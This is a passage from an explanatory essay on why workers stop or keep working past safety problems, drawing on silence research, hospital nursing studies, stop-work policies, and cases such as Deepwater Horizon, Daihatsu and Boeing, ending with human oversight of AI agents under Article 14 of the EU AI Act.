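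They trace this perception mainly to managers, who dislike criticism from below and often assume that employees look after themselves and don't know what is best for the company. A manager who thinks this way will take an objection to a new plan as resistance to change. Employees then generalise from how managers respond. If someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the company punishes dissent, even if the two events were unrelated. If managers ignore a few suggestions, people may decide that managers ignore them all. A worker's estimates of *c* and *r* can therefore be badly wrong, and she won't correct them while she stays silent, because she never sees what would have happened if she had spoken up.

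Fear and futility need different remedies. Even if workers are convinced that nobody will ever hold a pull against them, they won't pull the cord if they also believe that a pull changes nothing and that nobody can trace the fault. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so even the small effort of reaching for the cord outweighs it. Quick repairs are not always enough either. With the ordinary-day figures above, a hostile supervisor who raised *c* to 1 would stop a worker from pulling the cord even if half of her pulls led to a fix.

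An anonymous reporting channel, which Morrison and Milliken recommend, would help show whether people at a plant keep quiet because they are afraid or because they think reporting is pointless, since only the frightened ones are likely to use it.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 people why they had kept quiet. All worked full time, in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising, and were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important, and only about half felt comfortable raising concerns in general. They gave these reasons, often more than one each:

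| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as troublemakers, complainers or the like | 30% |
| It would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They might lose a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% |

The order of the reasons in the table means little, because each differs from the next by one person. The range of reasons matters more, since a company that promises not to retaliate addresses only one of them. A woman at a consulting firm told the researchers that she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

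Milliken and her co-authors suggest that colleagues trust a person with a label like "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, so she gets less information and cooperation. Her work then suffers, which makes the label look accurate. An assembly worker also depends on her teammates, so losing their goodwill could hurt her as much as a warning from the company.

The study has a narrow base. Its participants were volunteers entered in a raffle for a restaurant voucher, and none of them had to decide within 55 seconds whether to stop a conveyor. They also described past decisions from memory, and people explaining years later why they stayed silent may give a more sensible reason than the one they had at the time.

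### Psychological safety and unspoken rules

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School is the researcher most closely associated with psychological safety, the degree to which people feel safe taking interpersonal risks at work, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) cites her research from the 1990s, which found that workers who felt safer reported more errors. A ward or plant with many reports may therefore be a better place than one with few, and Georgetown's count of cord pulls is hard to interpret for the same reason.

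According to Tucker and Edmondson, managers have to ask for concerns and admit their own errors to make people feel safe, but they don't have to be especially warm or friendly. In the inequality, asking for concerns and admitting errors lowers *c*, but it doesn't affect *r* unless the manager also acts on what people tell her.

The inequality makes the decision look more deliberate than it often is. Milliken and her co-authors compare their interviewees' reasoning to an expected-utility calculation, in which people weigh each outcome by its likelihood, but warn that the comparison leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they tend to overestimate the danger.

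In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of people's unquestioned beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where such beliefs seemed to make employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. *Be a Model, Not a Critic* interprets their work as showing that people deciding whether to speak usually rely on these self-protective beliefs rather than on the formal systems available to them. It adds that silence has its own rewards, since colleagues may think a quiet person fits in or knows how to play the game.

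These findings are a problem for companies that try to change behaviour by changing the cost of stopping. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* points out that the established remedies assume people deliberately weigh the risk and effect of speaking up, and proposes that the shared assumptions teams and organisations develop also influence them. A worker who has absorbed the rule "don't stop the line for small things" may never consider what would happen if they pulled the cord today. The NUMMI workers who avoided stopping the line out of old habit fit this description. The inequality is then a better guide to which conditions favour stopping than to how workers decide, and workers may take a long time to notice that a company has lowered the cost.

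### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

The worker often has a third choice, which is to work around the problem so that the job in front of her comes out right but the cause remains. Tucker and Edmondson studied this among hospital nurses, who seldom have anything like a line to stop but must constantly decide whether to raise a problem or deal with it quietly.

The researchers observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and later interviewed 12 nurses at seven of the hospitals. They chose every hospital after the first for its reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems, such as missing medication, broken equipment or a regular meal for a diabetic patient.

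In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. One night nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took several sets from another unit so that her colleagues would have some too. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and whoever supplied it never learned of the shortage.

For the remaining 7%, the researchers counted any action that drew attention to the problem, even if it led to nothing. In one case, an intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to another unit and left him on his specialised bed, which intensive care needed back. The receiving nurse rang the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened and prevent a repeat, rather than simply returning the bed. She began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble".

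Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to these failures. At the rate the researchers observed, a nurse would meet six or seven failures in a shift, so each took about five minutes. Tracing a linen shortage to its source would probably take longer, and most of the benefit would go to nurses working other nights. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that the lost time cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year, although they assumed that failures took 8% of a shift, and 33 minutes is closer to 7%.

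Nurses held back partly out of fear and partly because speaking up seemed futile. Seventy per cent of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Nurses who needed help tended to ask someone they were close to, even if someone else was better placed to correct the problem. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but said, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

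The inequality leaves out another reason nurses worked around problems. Seven of nine interviewees said they felt gratified when they got around an obstacle and could go on caring for a patient. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at solving minor problems and returning to their patients. Tucker told the paper that nurses put everything they had into looking after each patient as well as they wanted to, "so there's nothing left over".

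This makes the nurses' behaviour easier to defend than silence about a known danger. They protected the patient in front of them, often at their own expense. Nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. Similarly, an assembly worker who takes a good clip from the next station's box protects that car but leaves the bad box in place.

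Many hospitals made matters worse when they "empowered" nurses by removing managers from daily work. This left nurses alone with problems that began in other departments and that only a manager had the standing to resolve. Tucker and Edmondson noticed that managers heard about more problems when they were present on the unit. They recommend that managers spend part of every shift there, help find causes, and follow through on suggestions.

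They also describe the employee from whom a hospital could learn most, jokingly calling her a "noisy complainer" and a "nosy troublemaker", among other names. Milliken's interviewees kept quiet to avoid almost exactly these labels.

The finding that nurses rarely raise causes is fairly strong, because the researchers watched them work instead of relying on their memories. Nurses who knew someone was watching would, if anything, have been more conscientious than usual. But about a third of the observation time was at one small community hospital, and an observer who leaves at the end of a shift would miss a nurse who raised the linen shortage at a meeting the following week. The explanations are less certain because they come from only a dozen interviews. The study can't show how many more problems nurses would raise if they had more time but the same managers.

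### Authority to stop an unsafe job

Companies in oil, construction and utilities often try to settle the question by declaring that any worker may stop an unsafe job, a policy called stop-work authority. American law protects employees who refuse dangerous work, but according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, it doesn't give them the same protection for stopping someone else's work, so a company policy can add to their protection.

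Most workers who have a stop-work policy may still not use it. The magazine reports a poll by the RAD Group, a consulting firm, of 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all had such a policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. They feared punishment or ostracism, and some knew that another department would have to speed up if theirs slowed down. Michael Allen, the firm's director of training, added that people assume somebody else will act.

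The poll gives only a rough idea of the gap between policy and practice. The article does not explain how the firm chose the workers, and the firm, a consultancy that trains people to intervene, benefits from a finding that they don't. Workers were also predicting their own behaviour, and they might overstate their courage or, just as easily, underestimate what they would do if a colleague were about to get hurt.

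Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on procedural, social and technical conditions around the job as well as on individual willingness. According to the summary in Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, workers worried about how others would react and whether they would seem credible. They disagreed about what was risky, and their experience and job security also affected whether they stopped. A formal policy helped because workers could give it as the reason for stopping, so the stop looked less like their own idea and was less likely to count against them.

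Focus groups are good at bringing out such reasons, but they can't show how often people stop. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they had continued a job they thought was dangerous.

Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, is more critical of the policies. For a master's thesis at Lund University, he interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in Western Canada. He found that formal stops were well meant, but the bureaucracy that followed and the possibility of a reprimand made them counterproductive. In practice, people prevented accidents by casually warning a colleague that he was standing in the wrong place.

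Greenshields's six interviews cannot support such a sweeping title, though the mechanism is believable. A quiet word takes almost no effort and works at once. But it has the same drawback as the nurse's borrowed linen: the man moves out of the way, and nobody asks why the job put him there. Greenshields includes the andon cord among his formal schemes, which is unfair to Toyota because most pulls are closer to a quiet word than to filling in a form.

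### Crews that stopped all the time

Havinga and his co-authors watched people work and noted every time a job stopped, whatever the reason. During a three-month study of a water utility, the lead researcher rode with six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks and burst pipes. Some crews were a single operator with a truck, and others had a second operator with an excavator. A scheduling office, which the paper calls Schedule & Dispatch, sent them from job to job.

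These crews stopped often. Single operators handed over at least part of the work on almost half the jobs the researcher saw, sometimes after only looking at the site. The two-person crews also handed some jobs back untouched. On more than half the days he observed, at least one job stopped. Usually the crew called the schedulers and explained what the job needed, and another crew did it later. Nobody had to persuade the crews to hand over a job, and new operators learned when to do so as part of learning the trade.

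The operators did not regard these as safety decisions. They stopped because another crew had better equipment or more people, because the job would outlast their shift, or because the repair would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Havinga said that stop-work programmes are meant for "real significant decisions", whereas the operators he observed considered many of their decisions insignificant.

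Written rules had little direct effect. Before certain hazardous tasks, crews had to complete a checklist, and they were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet every requirement. All but one of the crews said at least one of that day's checklists contained a requirement they could not meet. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in stopping because the next crew would have the same tools and problem.

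Crews also did a superficial job of the slower vehicle checks required at the start of each shift. They expected comments from supervisors and schedulers if they took the time to do every check thoroughly, which one operator estimated would take a two-person crew two hours.

The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once. An operator realised that his job was inside a rail corridor and rang the office to say he needed a rail observer. The checklist contained that requirement, but he did not open it before or just after calling. He evidently knew the rule already. Somebody could also arrange to meet it, unlike the impossible items.

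The inequality explains most of this quite well. An operator could hand a job back with a phone call, and the work would then probably get done properly, so *c* was low and *r* was high. Stopping over an impossible checklist item would also have taken little effort, but it could not have changed anything.

The study's numbers are limited evidence of how crews respond to danger, because Havinga and his co-authors counted every case in which a crew considered not finishing a job, or decided not to finish it, at the assigned time with its standard crew. The count includes stops made because a shift was ending or customers were about to cook dinner. A crew that readily hands over an inconvenient job might still carry on with a dangerous one if stopping meant an argument. Operators said that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue without being punished, but the researcher did not see this himself.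 The study also covered only one organisation, and local supervisors arranged which crews he visited.

### Courage or another crew

Many safety programmes assume that workers know when to stop but lack the confidence or permission. These programmes declare that everyone has the authority to stop, and they train people to speak up. Eddie Greer of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals told Safety+Health that many deaths and injuries "would go away" if stopping became part of the culture. Havinga and his co-authors think organisations would do better to give workers another way to finish the job, such as a specialised crew that workers can call in directly.

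The evidence for training is mixed. Havinga's paper cites aviation research in which some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. But it also reports that crew resource management, the broader teamwork training that included these courses, has not been found to improve safety. Aviation accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect, so this is weak evidence that the training fails and better evidence that confidence in a classroom is not enough.

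Declared authority to stop work can also become a threat to the worker, as the obligation to pull the cord did for the filmed worker at Mazda. Many companies ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets the company hold them responsible if they carry on and somebody gets hurt. This raises *L* in the inequality and should produce more stops, but if stopping is still unpleasant, the worker has something to fear either way. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager who supports stop-work policies, told Safety+Health that they can become "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because the employer should not be providing unsafe work in the first place.

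When a worker hands over a job, the hazard may go with it. Bertolet insists that an employer can't respond to a stop by finding another worker willing to do the job. At the water utility, the operator told the schedulers what was wrong and what the next crew would need, so a handover usually improved the job. Without that information, or without better equipment to send, the work would pass to whoever was least cautious.

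The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Havinga and his co-authors also want training, but they want workers to learn when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. Their alternative cannot cover every case. If a colleague is about to step under a suspended load, there is no time to look for another crew, and a worker needs to feel able to shout. Weber's participants also had good reason to value a written authority, because not every supervisor is as accommodating as this utility's schedulers.

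A company could find out which approach it needs by comparing how often workers stop similar hazardous jobs on days with and without a spare crew. If workers stopped only when a spare crew could take over, more assertiveness training would probably do little. If they carried on even when one was available, fear or habit would be the more likely explanation.

Toyota's andon combines the two approaches by giving a worker permission to stop and a team leader who can help her finish. Pulling the cord then becomes an ordinary step in building the car, much as phoning the schedulers was for the water crews. But those crews also depended on a replacement crew being available. When there was none and the repair was urgent, the operators talked it over with the schedulers and kept working.

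## Stop rules tested by tight schedules

Even water crews who had little reason to fear blame kept working when a repair was urgent. So when the schedule is tight, protecting the person who stops may not be enough. Someone may also have to move the deadline, slow the line or send more people. The four views differ on this.

| View | Is it enough to protect the person who stops? | What would count against the view |
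|---|---|---|
| Workers stop when help comes quickly | Yes, while someone is still free to help | Help is at hand and people still carry on past the problem |
| The cord puts pressure on whoever pulls it | No, the job needs more time or more people | Workers with no time to spare keep reporting problems |
| Delivery pressure wears stop rules down | Only for a while | People use a rule as much after ten years of pressure as at the start |
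| Each worker weighs the cost of stopping | Yes, if stopping also gets the problem fixed | People who face no penalty and expect a fix still carry on |

Official inquiries have examined an oil rig, a car maker and an aircraft factory where people carried on instead of stopping. The evidence about a hospital where people did speak up comes mostly from the hospital itself.

### Virginia Mason's safety alerts

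Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adopted Toyota's methods in 2002. Its version of the stop cord is the Patient Safety Alert. The trade article *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) reports that staff who see something that could harm a patient must "stop the line" at once, and that the alert starts an investigation.

Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, wanted an executive, not a supervisor, to answer each alert. According to the Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, he asked everyone at an executive committee meeting to promise to drop what they were doing and respond. An executive can postpone an operation or take up a fault with another department, which a team leader usually can't, though a nurse may find an executive more alarming than a team leader.

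The committee first agreed that alerts were for near misses or actual harm. Later, staff could submit one by phone or online if they thought a patient might come to harm. The hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014 and averaged 879 a month by the end of that year, against a goal of 1,000, according to the Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If the alerts began soon after 2002, they averaged about 350 a month over the whole period, so the rate at the end of 2014 was two and a half times the average.

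The wider definition and easier reporting would have raised the number of alerts even if nobody had become more willing to speak up. A target of 1,000 could also encourage people to report trivial problems, just as Oshawa's target of six pulls a day could encourage workers there to overlook real ones. Still, staff would hardly have raised 879 alerts a month if they had been afraid to speak up.

The alerts are weaker evidence that work stopped. With 29 a day, executives can't have stopped their other work for each one, so the hospital must have passed most of them to other people. Some must have been reports sent after the event, when there was nothing left to stop.

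There is not much evidence on harm either. In 2004, two years after Virginia Mason turned to Toyota's methods, an avoidable error there killed a patient. More recently, it was one of 12 American hospitals to earn 26 straight "A" safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota's book*. A critic writing for KevinMD (2016) said the hospital was doing "about as well as Toyota", meaning badly, because Toyota had recalled more than 11 million vehicles that year. The grades are better evidence than the recalls, but they can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of everything else the hospital did well.

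The figures also don't show how many alerts staff raised on the busiest days. Kuntz and his colleagues found that crowding made German hospitals more dangerous. If Virginia Mason's staff raised fewer alerts per patient on crowded days, the system was failing when patients most needed it, and a rising annual total could hide this.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Transocean owned the rig and was drilling the well for BP, and everyone on board had stop-work authority.

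The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate reported in January 2011 that the project had been almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

That evening the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it by lowering the pressure inside and watching for oil or gas flowing in. With a good seal, the pressure in the drill pipe would have stayed at zero after they bled it off, but it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch.

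The crew discussed the pressure and repeated the test through a different pipe, where they saw no flow. One of Transocean's supervisors attributed the pressure to a harmless "bladder effect", and BP's representatives on the rig accepted the test as a success. The crew then went on removing the heavy drilling mud that was holding back the gas, and the rig exploded less than two hours later.

The Commission concluded that the misread test was a major cause of the blowout. BP, Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton, had also made decisions that increased the risk, and the Commission found that many of these saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not". Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said he had seen no one consciously put money ahead of safety. Both can be true, because people who are six weeks late will probably accept a reassuring explanation more quickly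 without noticing that they are.

Fear may also have played a part. Transocean had commissioned a survey of the rig a few weeks earlier, and the Commission reported that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Jason Anderson, the supervisor who offered the reassuring explanation, and others on the drilling crew died, so nobody can know who had doubts but kept quiet.

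The surviving evidence suggests, though, that the people in charge of the test believed the well was sealed. A worker who thinks there is almost no chance of a real fault won't stop work, however well the company protects her. More time might have helped if the crew had used it to question the odd reading or consult engineers on shore, but a crew sure of its answer has no reason to do either.

American regulators later wrote stop-work authority into the offshore safety rules. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) finds those rules too weak on worker participation. They did not provide for safety representatives elected by the workers or require companies to involve contractors, who made up most of the crew on the Deepwater Horizon. The Board also looked at how stop-work authority affects workers' liability, a concern that safety managers also have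 about stop-work pledges.

Workplace Fairness' *Deepwater Horizon* reports that four of the Board's recommendations asked the offshore regulator to strengthen workers' participation. Its author feared the Board was about to retreat from them. These recommendations put the Board closer to Parker and Slaughter, who wanted collective rights, than to those who would train individuals to speak up. Elected representatives might well have dealt with the fear of reprisals, but they would not have explained what the pressure reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch meant.

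### Falsified tests at Daihatsu

Taiichi Ohno had stop buttons installed at Daihatsu, which Toyota now owns. In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted falsifying crash-test results for four models. Fortune (2023) reported that December that an independent committee had since found 174 irregularities in 64 models, including cars Daihatsu supplied to Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989, and they became more frequent from 2014.

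The law set the stop rule at Daihatsu. A car maker may not sell a model until it passes certification tests, so a failed test holds up the whole project. Some staff falsified results and manipulated data, and their projects went ahead.

The committee blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule" and managers' lack of expertise in the summary of its findings (quoted in Manila Bulletin, 2023). It added that nobody would have detected a deception. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, told reporters that employees faced intense pressure to pass crash tests at the first attempt, because each extra test destroyed another car. He described the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven", according to the Daily Sabah.

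Top Gear Philippines quotes the committee's finding that tight deadlines had created an environment where "the frontline could not ask for help when they needed it". Kaiami also said that those in charge on the ground were under so much pressure that they could not report problems to their superiors, and that senior managers' lack of involvement was a problem (CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*).

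This case fits all four views well, so it doesn't help much in choosing among them. Nobody was free to help, a failure exposed whoever had to report it, matters got worse as the workload grew, and people who were honest faced serious consequences with little prospect of a remedy.

The pressure to pass first time is more informative. An engineer whose car had just failed needed a second car, another test date and perhaps weeks to change the design. A promise not to blame him would have provided none of these. If the committee was right that the schedule was rigid, protecting him from blame could not have been enough. Extra time alone might not have been enough either, since some people would still have hidden a failure their managers considered unforgivable.

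Without the number of tests in each period, the increase after 2014 is only weak evidence that the rule became less effective over time. The committee did link the misconduct to Daihatsu's decision to develop more models, which fits that explanation. But more models also mean more tests to falsify, and older records are less likely to survive.

Daihatsu's case shows that a company can teach assembly workers to stop for a loose clip while its engineers feel unable to report a failed crash test. None of this happened on an assembly line, so it doesn't show that Daihatsu's stop buttons had failed. Toyota (2024) announced that investigators had also found irregularities in power tests of three diesel engines at Toyota Industries, another company in the group, which grew out of Sakichi Toyoda's loom business.

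Daihatsu halted shipments of every model it had developed, and its Japanese factories stayed shut until at least the end of January 2024. Toyota and Daihatsu said they knew of no accidents resulting from the falsified tests, but Daihatsu lost far more production during the shutdown than it could have lost by repeating a few crash tests.

### A manager asks Boeing to stop the line

In 2018 Boeing was trying to raise 737 production at its factory in Renton, near Seattle, from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, testified that employees were working seven days a week and that overtime had more than doubled, The Daily Herald reported.

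Pierson gave Congress his emails from the time, which appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Captain Edward F. Pierson* (2019). On 9 June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, who led the 737 programme, that the workforce was exhausted and 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory. He said that people were bypassing established processes, some deliberately and some without realising it, and that he was now hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aeroplane. He asked Campbell to shut down the line so that workers could finish the aircraft outside before turning to those inside.

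Campbell answered early the next morning. He thanked Pierson and promised to remind everyone that safety and quality came before the schedule, but he did not mention shutting down the line. They met in July. According to Pierson's email afterwards, Campbell was willing to limit overtime and had agreed to ask for more analysis of recent defects. Pierson later recalled telling a Boeing leader that he had seen the military halt operations over lesser safety concerns. The leader replied that the military "isn't a profit-making organization", Pierson told KIRO 7.

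The line kept running. Pierson retired later that year and wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December. In February 2019 the company told him that it had seen no sign of hidden quality problems in its inspections or in the performance of aircraft in service.

Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to flight-control software. Pierson suggested a link to production problems, which Boeing called "completely unfounded". The crashes therefore don't prove that he was right about the factory, but the emails he and Campbell wrote at the time are still good evidence of how the company handled a request to stop.

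They show no sign that Boeing punished Pierson for asking. His boss thanked him, met him and made several promises, but the schedule did not change. Other people had more to fear than a senior manager with a 30-year naval career behind him. Pierson described daily meetings at which executives berated managers about late work in front of more than 100 colleagues. In an internal survey of November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation.

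### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an exit. The four bolts that should have held it down were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed how this happened in its report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

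A 737 moves through ten positions in the Renton factory. If workers can't finish a job at one position, the aircraft can move to the next with the job unfinished, which Boeing calls "traveled work". On 1 September 2023, near the start of the line, Boeing staff found five bad rivets beside the door plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. On 6 September a Boeing inspector found that somebody had painted over the rivets instead of replacing them. Five days later Boeing again refused to accept them.

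Boeing had an electronic tracker that staff could use to call for help and to escalate a request through three levels of management. This request reached the top level on 17 September, more than two weeks after the first call, and by then the aircraft was at the last position. Replacing rivets on an airliner takes longer than fitting a clip on a Camry, but the bigger difference is that a Toyota line stops by default at the end of the cycle if nobody has dealt with the problem, whereas this aircraft kept moving with the problem unresolved.

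Someone had to open the plug to reach the rivets. On Sunday, 17 September, a supervisor found that nobody who could do this was available and decided the job would have to wait for the door team. That evening, someone noted in the tracker that any removal first needed a written record, which would have listed the bolts to put back and required an inspection.

Someone opened the plug the next morning without making the record. The most experienced member of the 24-person door team was on leave that day and the next. On the evening of 19 September, when no door team was on shift, someone closed the plug without its bolts. The inspector who signed off the rivet job the following day checked the paperwork, which did not mention the plug.

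The NTSB never found out who opened or closed it, so there is no way to tell whether those people were in a hurry, did not know the rule, or knew it and decided to skip it. Knowing which was true would help in assessing all four views.

### What Boeing's workers said about pressure

The NTSB interviewed 15 people from the production line, including managers and some of Spirit's contractors, about the working environment. Several mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none said they had been pressed to do work beyond their abilities. Most were comfortable taking a concern to their manager. Few had used Boeing's formal reporting system, Speak Up. A few doubted that a report would achieve anything or thought it might reflect badly on them, and one manager said he had some fear of reprisal.

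Value the Markets' news story *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* gives a harsher picture. It reports that workers told investigators they felt pressured to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. The NTSB's summary is the better guide to what most of them said, but it may still be too favourable, since the people the NTSB interviewed after the accident had reason to be careful. One team leader felt he had suffered reprisals while the company was trying to find out who had opened the plug.

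Boeing's workers complained about the removal procedure in 35 Speak Up reports between January 2019 and April 2024, though some may have come after the accident. The instructions were more than 50 pages long, and more of those pages covered when a record was unnecessary than when it was required. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, but people still removed parts without a record.

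The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It did not list schedule pressure as a cause, but it criticised how Boeing had increased production. The company had lost many experienced workers after the 737 MAX crashes and during the pandemic. From 2022 it hired quickly to raise output again, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing, without assessing the risk. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to between 25% and 30% in a decade.

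This partly resembles Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, because output recovered faster than the skills it depended on. But the experienced workers left because of a grounding and a pandemic, not because managers had cut training time to meet a target.

In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations from around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf and had formal power to hold them back, and according to the FAA had already decided that this one did not comply.

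The NTSB also did not consider its interviews conclusive. Its report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, recommends that the FAA convene an independent panel on the safety culture of Boeing's airliner business.

### When the schedule did give way

WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reports that the FAA temporarily capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the accident. Renton had been producing between 30 and 38 a month beforehand, according to the NTSB, so the cap prevented an increase but did not force a cut. It was still useful because the factory's many new workers could improve at the existing rate before having to work faster.

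Boeing also changed the default on the line with its "move ready" process, under which an aircraft may not go to the next position until workers have completed certain parts of the build. This is the closest of the four cases to Toyota's fixed-position stop. A mechanic with an unfinished job doesn't have to ask anyone to hold the aircraft, and so needs less courage.

However, the rule has an exception that lets Boeing move an unfinished aircraft if it has assessed the risk and made a plan to reduce it. Some exception is reasonable, since holding one aircraft for a trivial part could delay all those behind it. But NASA could also waive its launch constraint, and did so every time until Challenger was lost. The share of aircraft that move under the exception, particularly late in the quarter, would show whether Boeing is starting to waive its rule routinely too.

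### Which predictions fail

These cases fit worst with the idea that protecting workers from retaliation is enough. Pierson asked for a stop without obvious harm to himself, but the line kept running. At Daihatsu, a guarantee against blame would not have supplied a second car for crash testing. Both cases fit the view that each worker weighs the downsides of stopping, because on that view workers also need a reasonable chance that the problem will be fixed. A promise not to retaliate doesn't give them that chance by itself.

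Quick help is not enough either. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew raised the odd pressure reading with experienced people already on the rig, who helped settle on the wrong explanation. The Boeing case better supports the emphasis on quick help, since help was slow and the one person who knew the job well was away. Advocates of this view discuss how soon the helper should arrive and who it should be, but the Deepwater Horizon case shows that the helper must also be able to recognise the danger.

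Parker and Slaughter are probably right that a tight schedule has to be relaxed, at least when the remedy takes longer than the schedule allows. But they are too pessimistic about whether workers under pressure will speak up. Virginia Mason's staff raised hundreds of alerts a month, even though hospital workers seldom have time to spare. Boeing's inspectors twice refused to accept the rivets on an aircraft while it was moving down the line.

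Delivery pressure doesn't always weaken a rule over time. Virginia Mason's alerts were still increasing after more than a decade, although they interrupt work less than a stopped line does. Boeing's records show that a removal procedure had worked badly for at least ten years, not that a good one had decayed. Daihatsu fits the prediction better, although its missing test numbers make this less certain.

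Protecting people therefore seems to help bring problems to light but do little to get work stopped, unless somebody with power over the schedule is prepared to use that power. Neither answer would necessarily have worked on the rig, because even a protected crew or a patient employer might not have recognised that the well was leaking.

### Stops that nobody investigates

All this evidence is seriously biased. Three of the four cases came to light because something had gone badly wrong, and an investigator who looks for pressure before a disaster will usually find it. Many wells must run weeks late without blowing out, but a presidential commission would not study a crew that distrusted a test result, waited until morning and found a leak. The Virginia Mason case has the opposite bias, because a hospital with poor results would have had less reason to publicise its alerts.

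Boeing's records provide rare evidence of people following the rule. A search found 62 occasions since 2018, on 28 aircraft, when people had opened or removed a door plug and made the required record. Only 24 of these were in the Renton factory, most before 2021, and the other 38 came after the aircraft had left it. The search could not detect unrecorded openings, but after the accident, airlines inspected the plugs on 169 other aircraft of the same model and found all the bolts in place. People had evidently followed the rule many times, though the records don't show how tight the schedule was when they did.

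The supervisor who decided on 17 September that the rivet work had to wait for the door team was also doing what Boeing's process required. Her decision became public only because someone else opened the plug the next morning.

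## People asked to stop AI systems at work

A stop cord or stop-work policy lets people halt other people's work. Employers now also expect staff to halt work done by software. Many of these programs are AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The person responsible for an agent may approve each action, watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong, or only check the finished work.

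### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is abnormal, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The supplier has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

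The safe-state condition follows the same reasoning as Toyota's fixed-position stop, since halting a program halfway through moving records could do more damage than letting it finish. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

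None of these rules apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for the first group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

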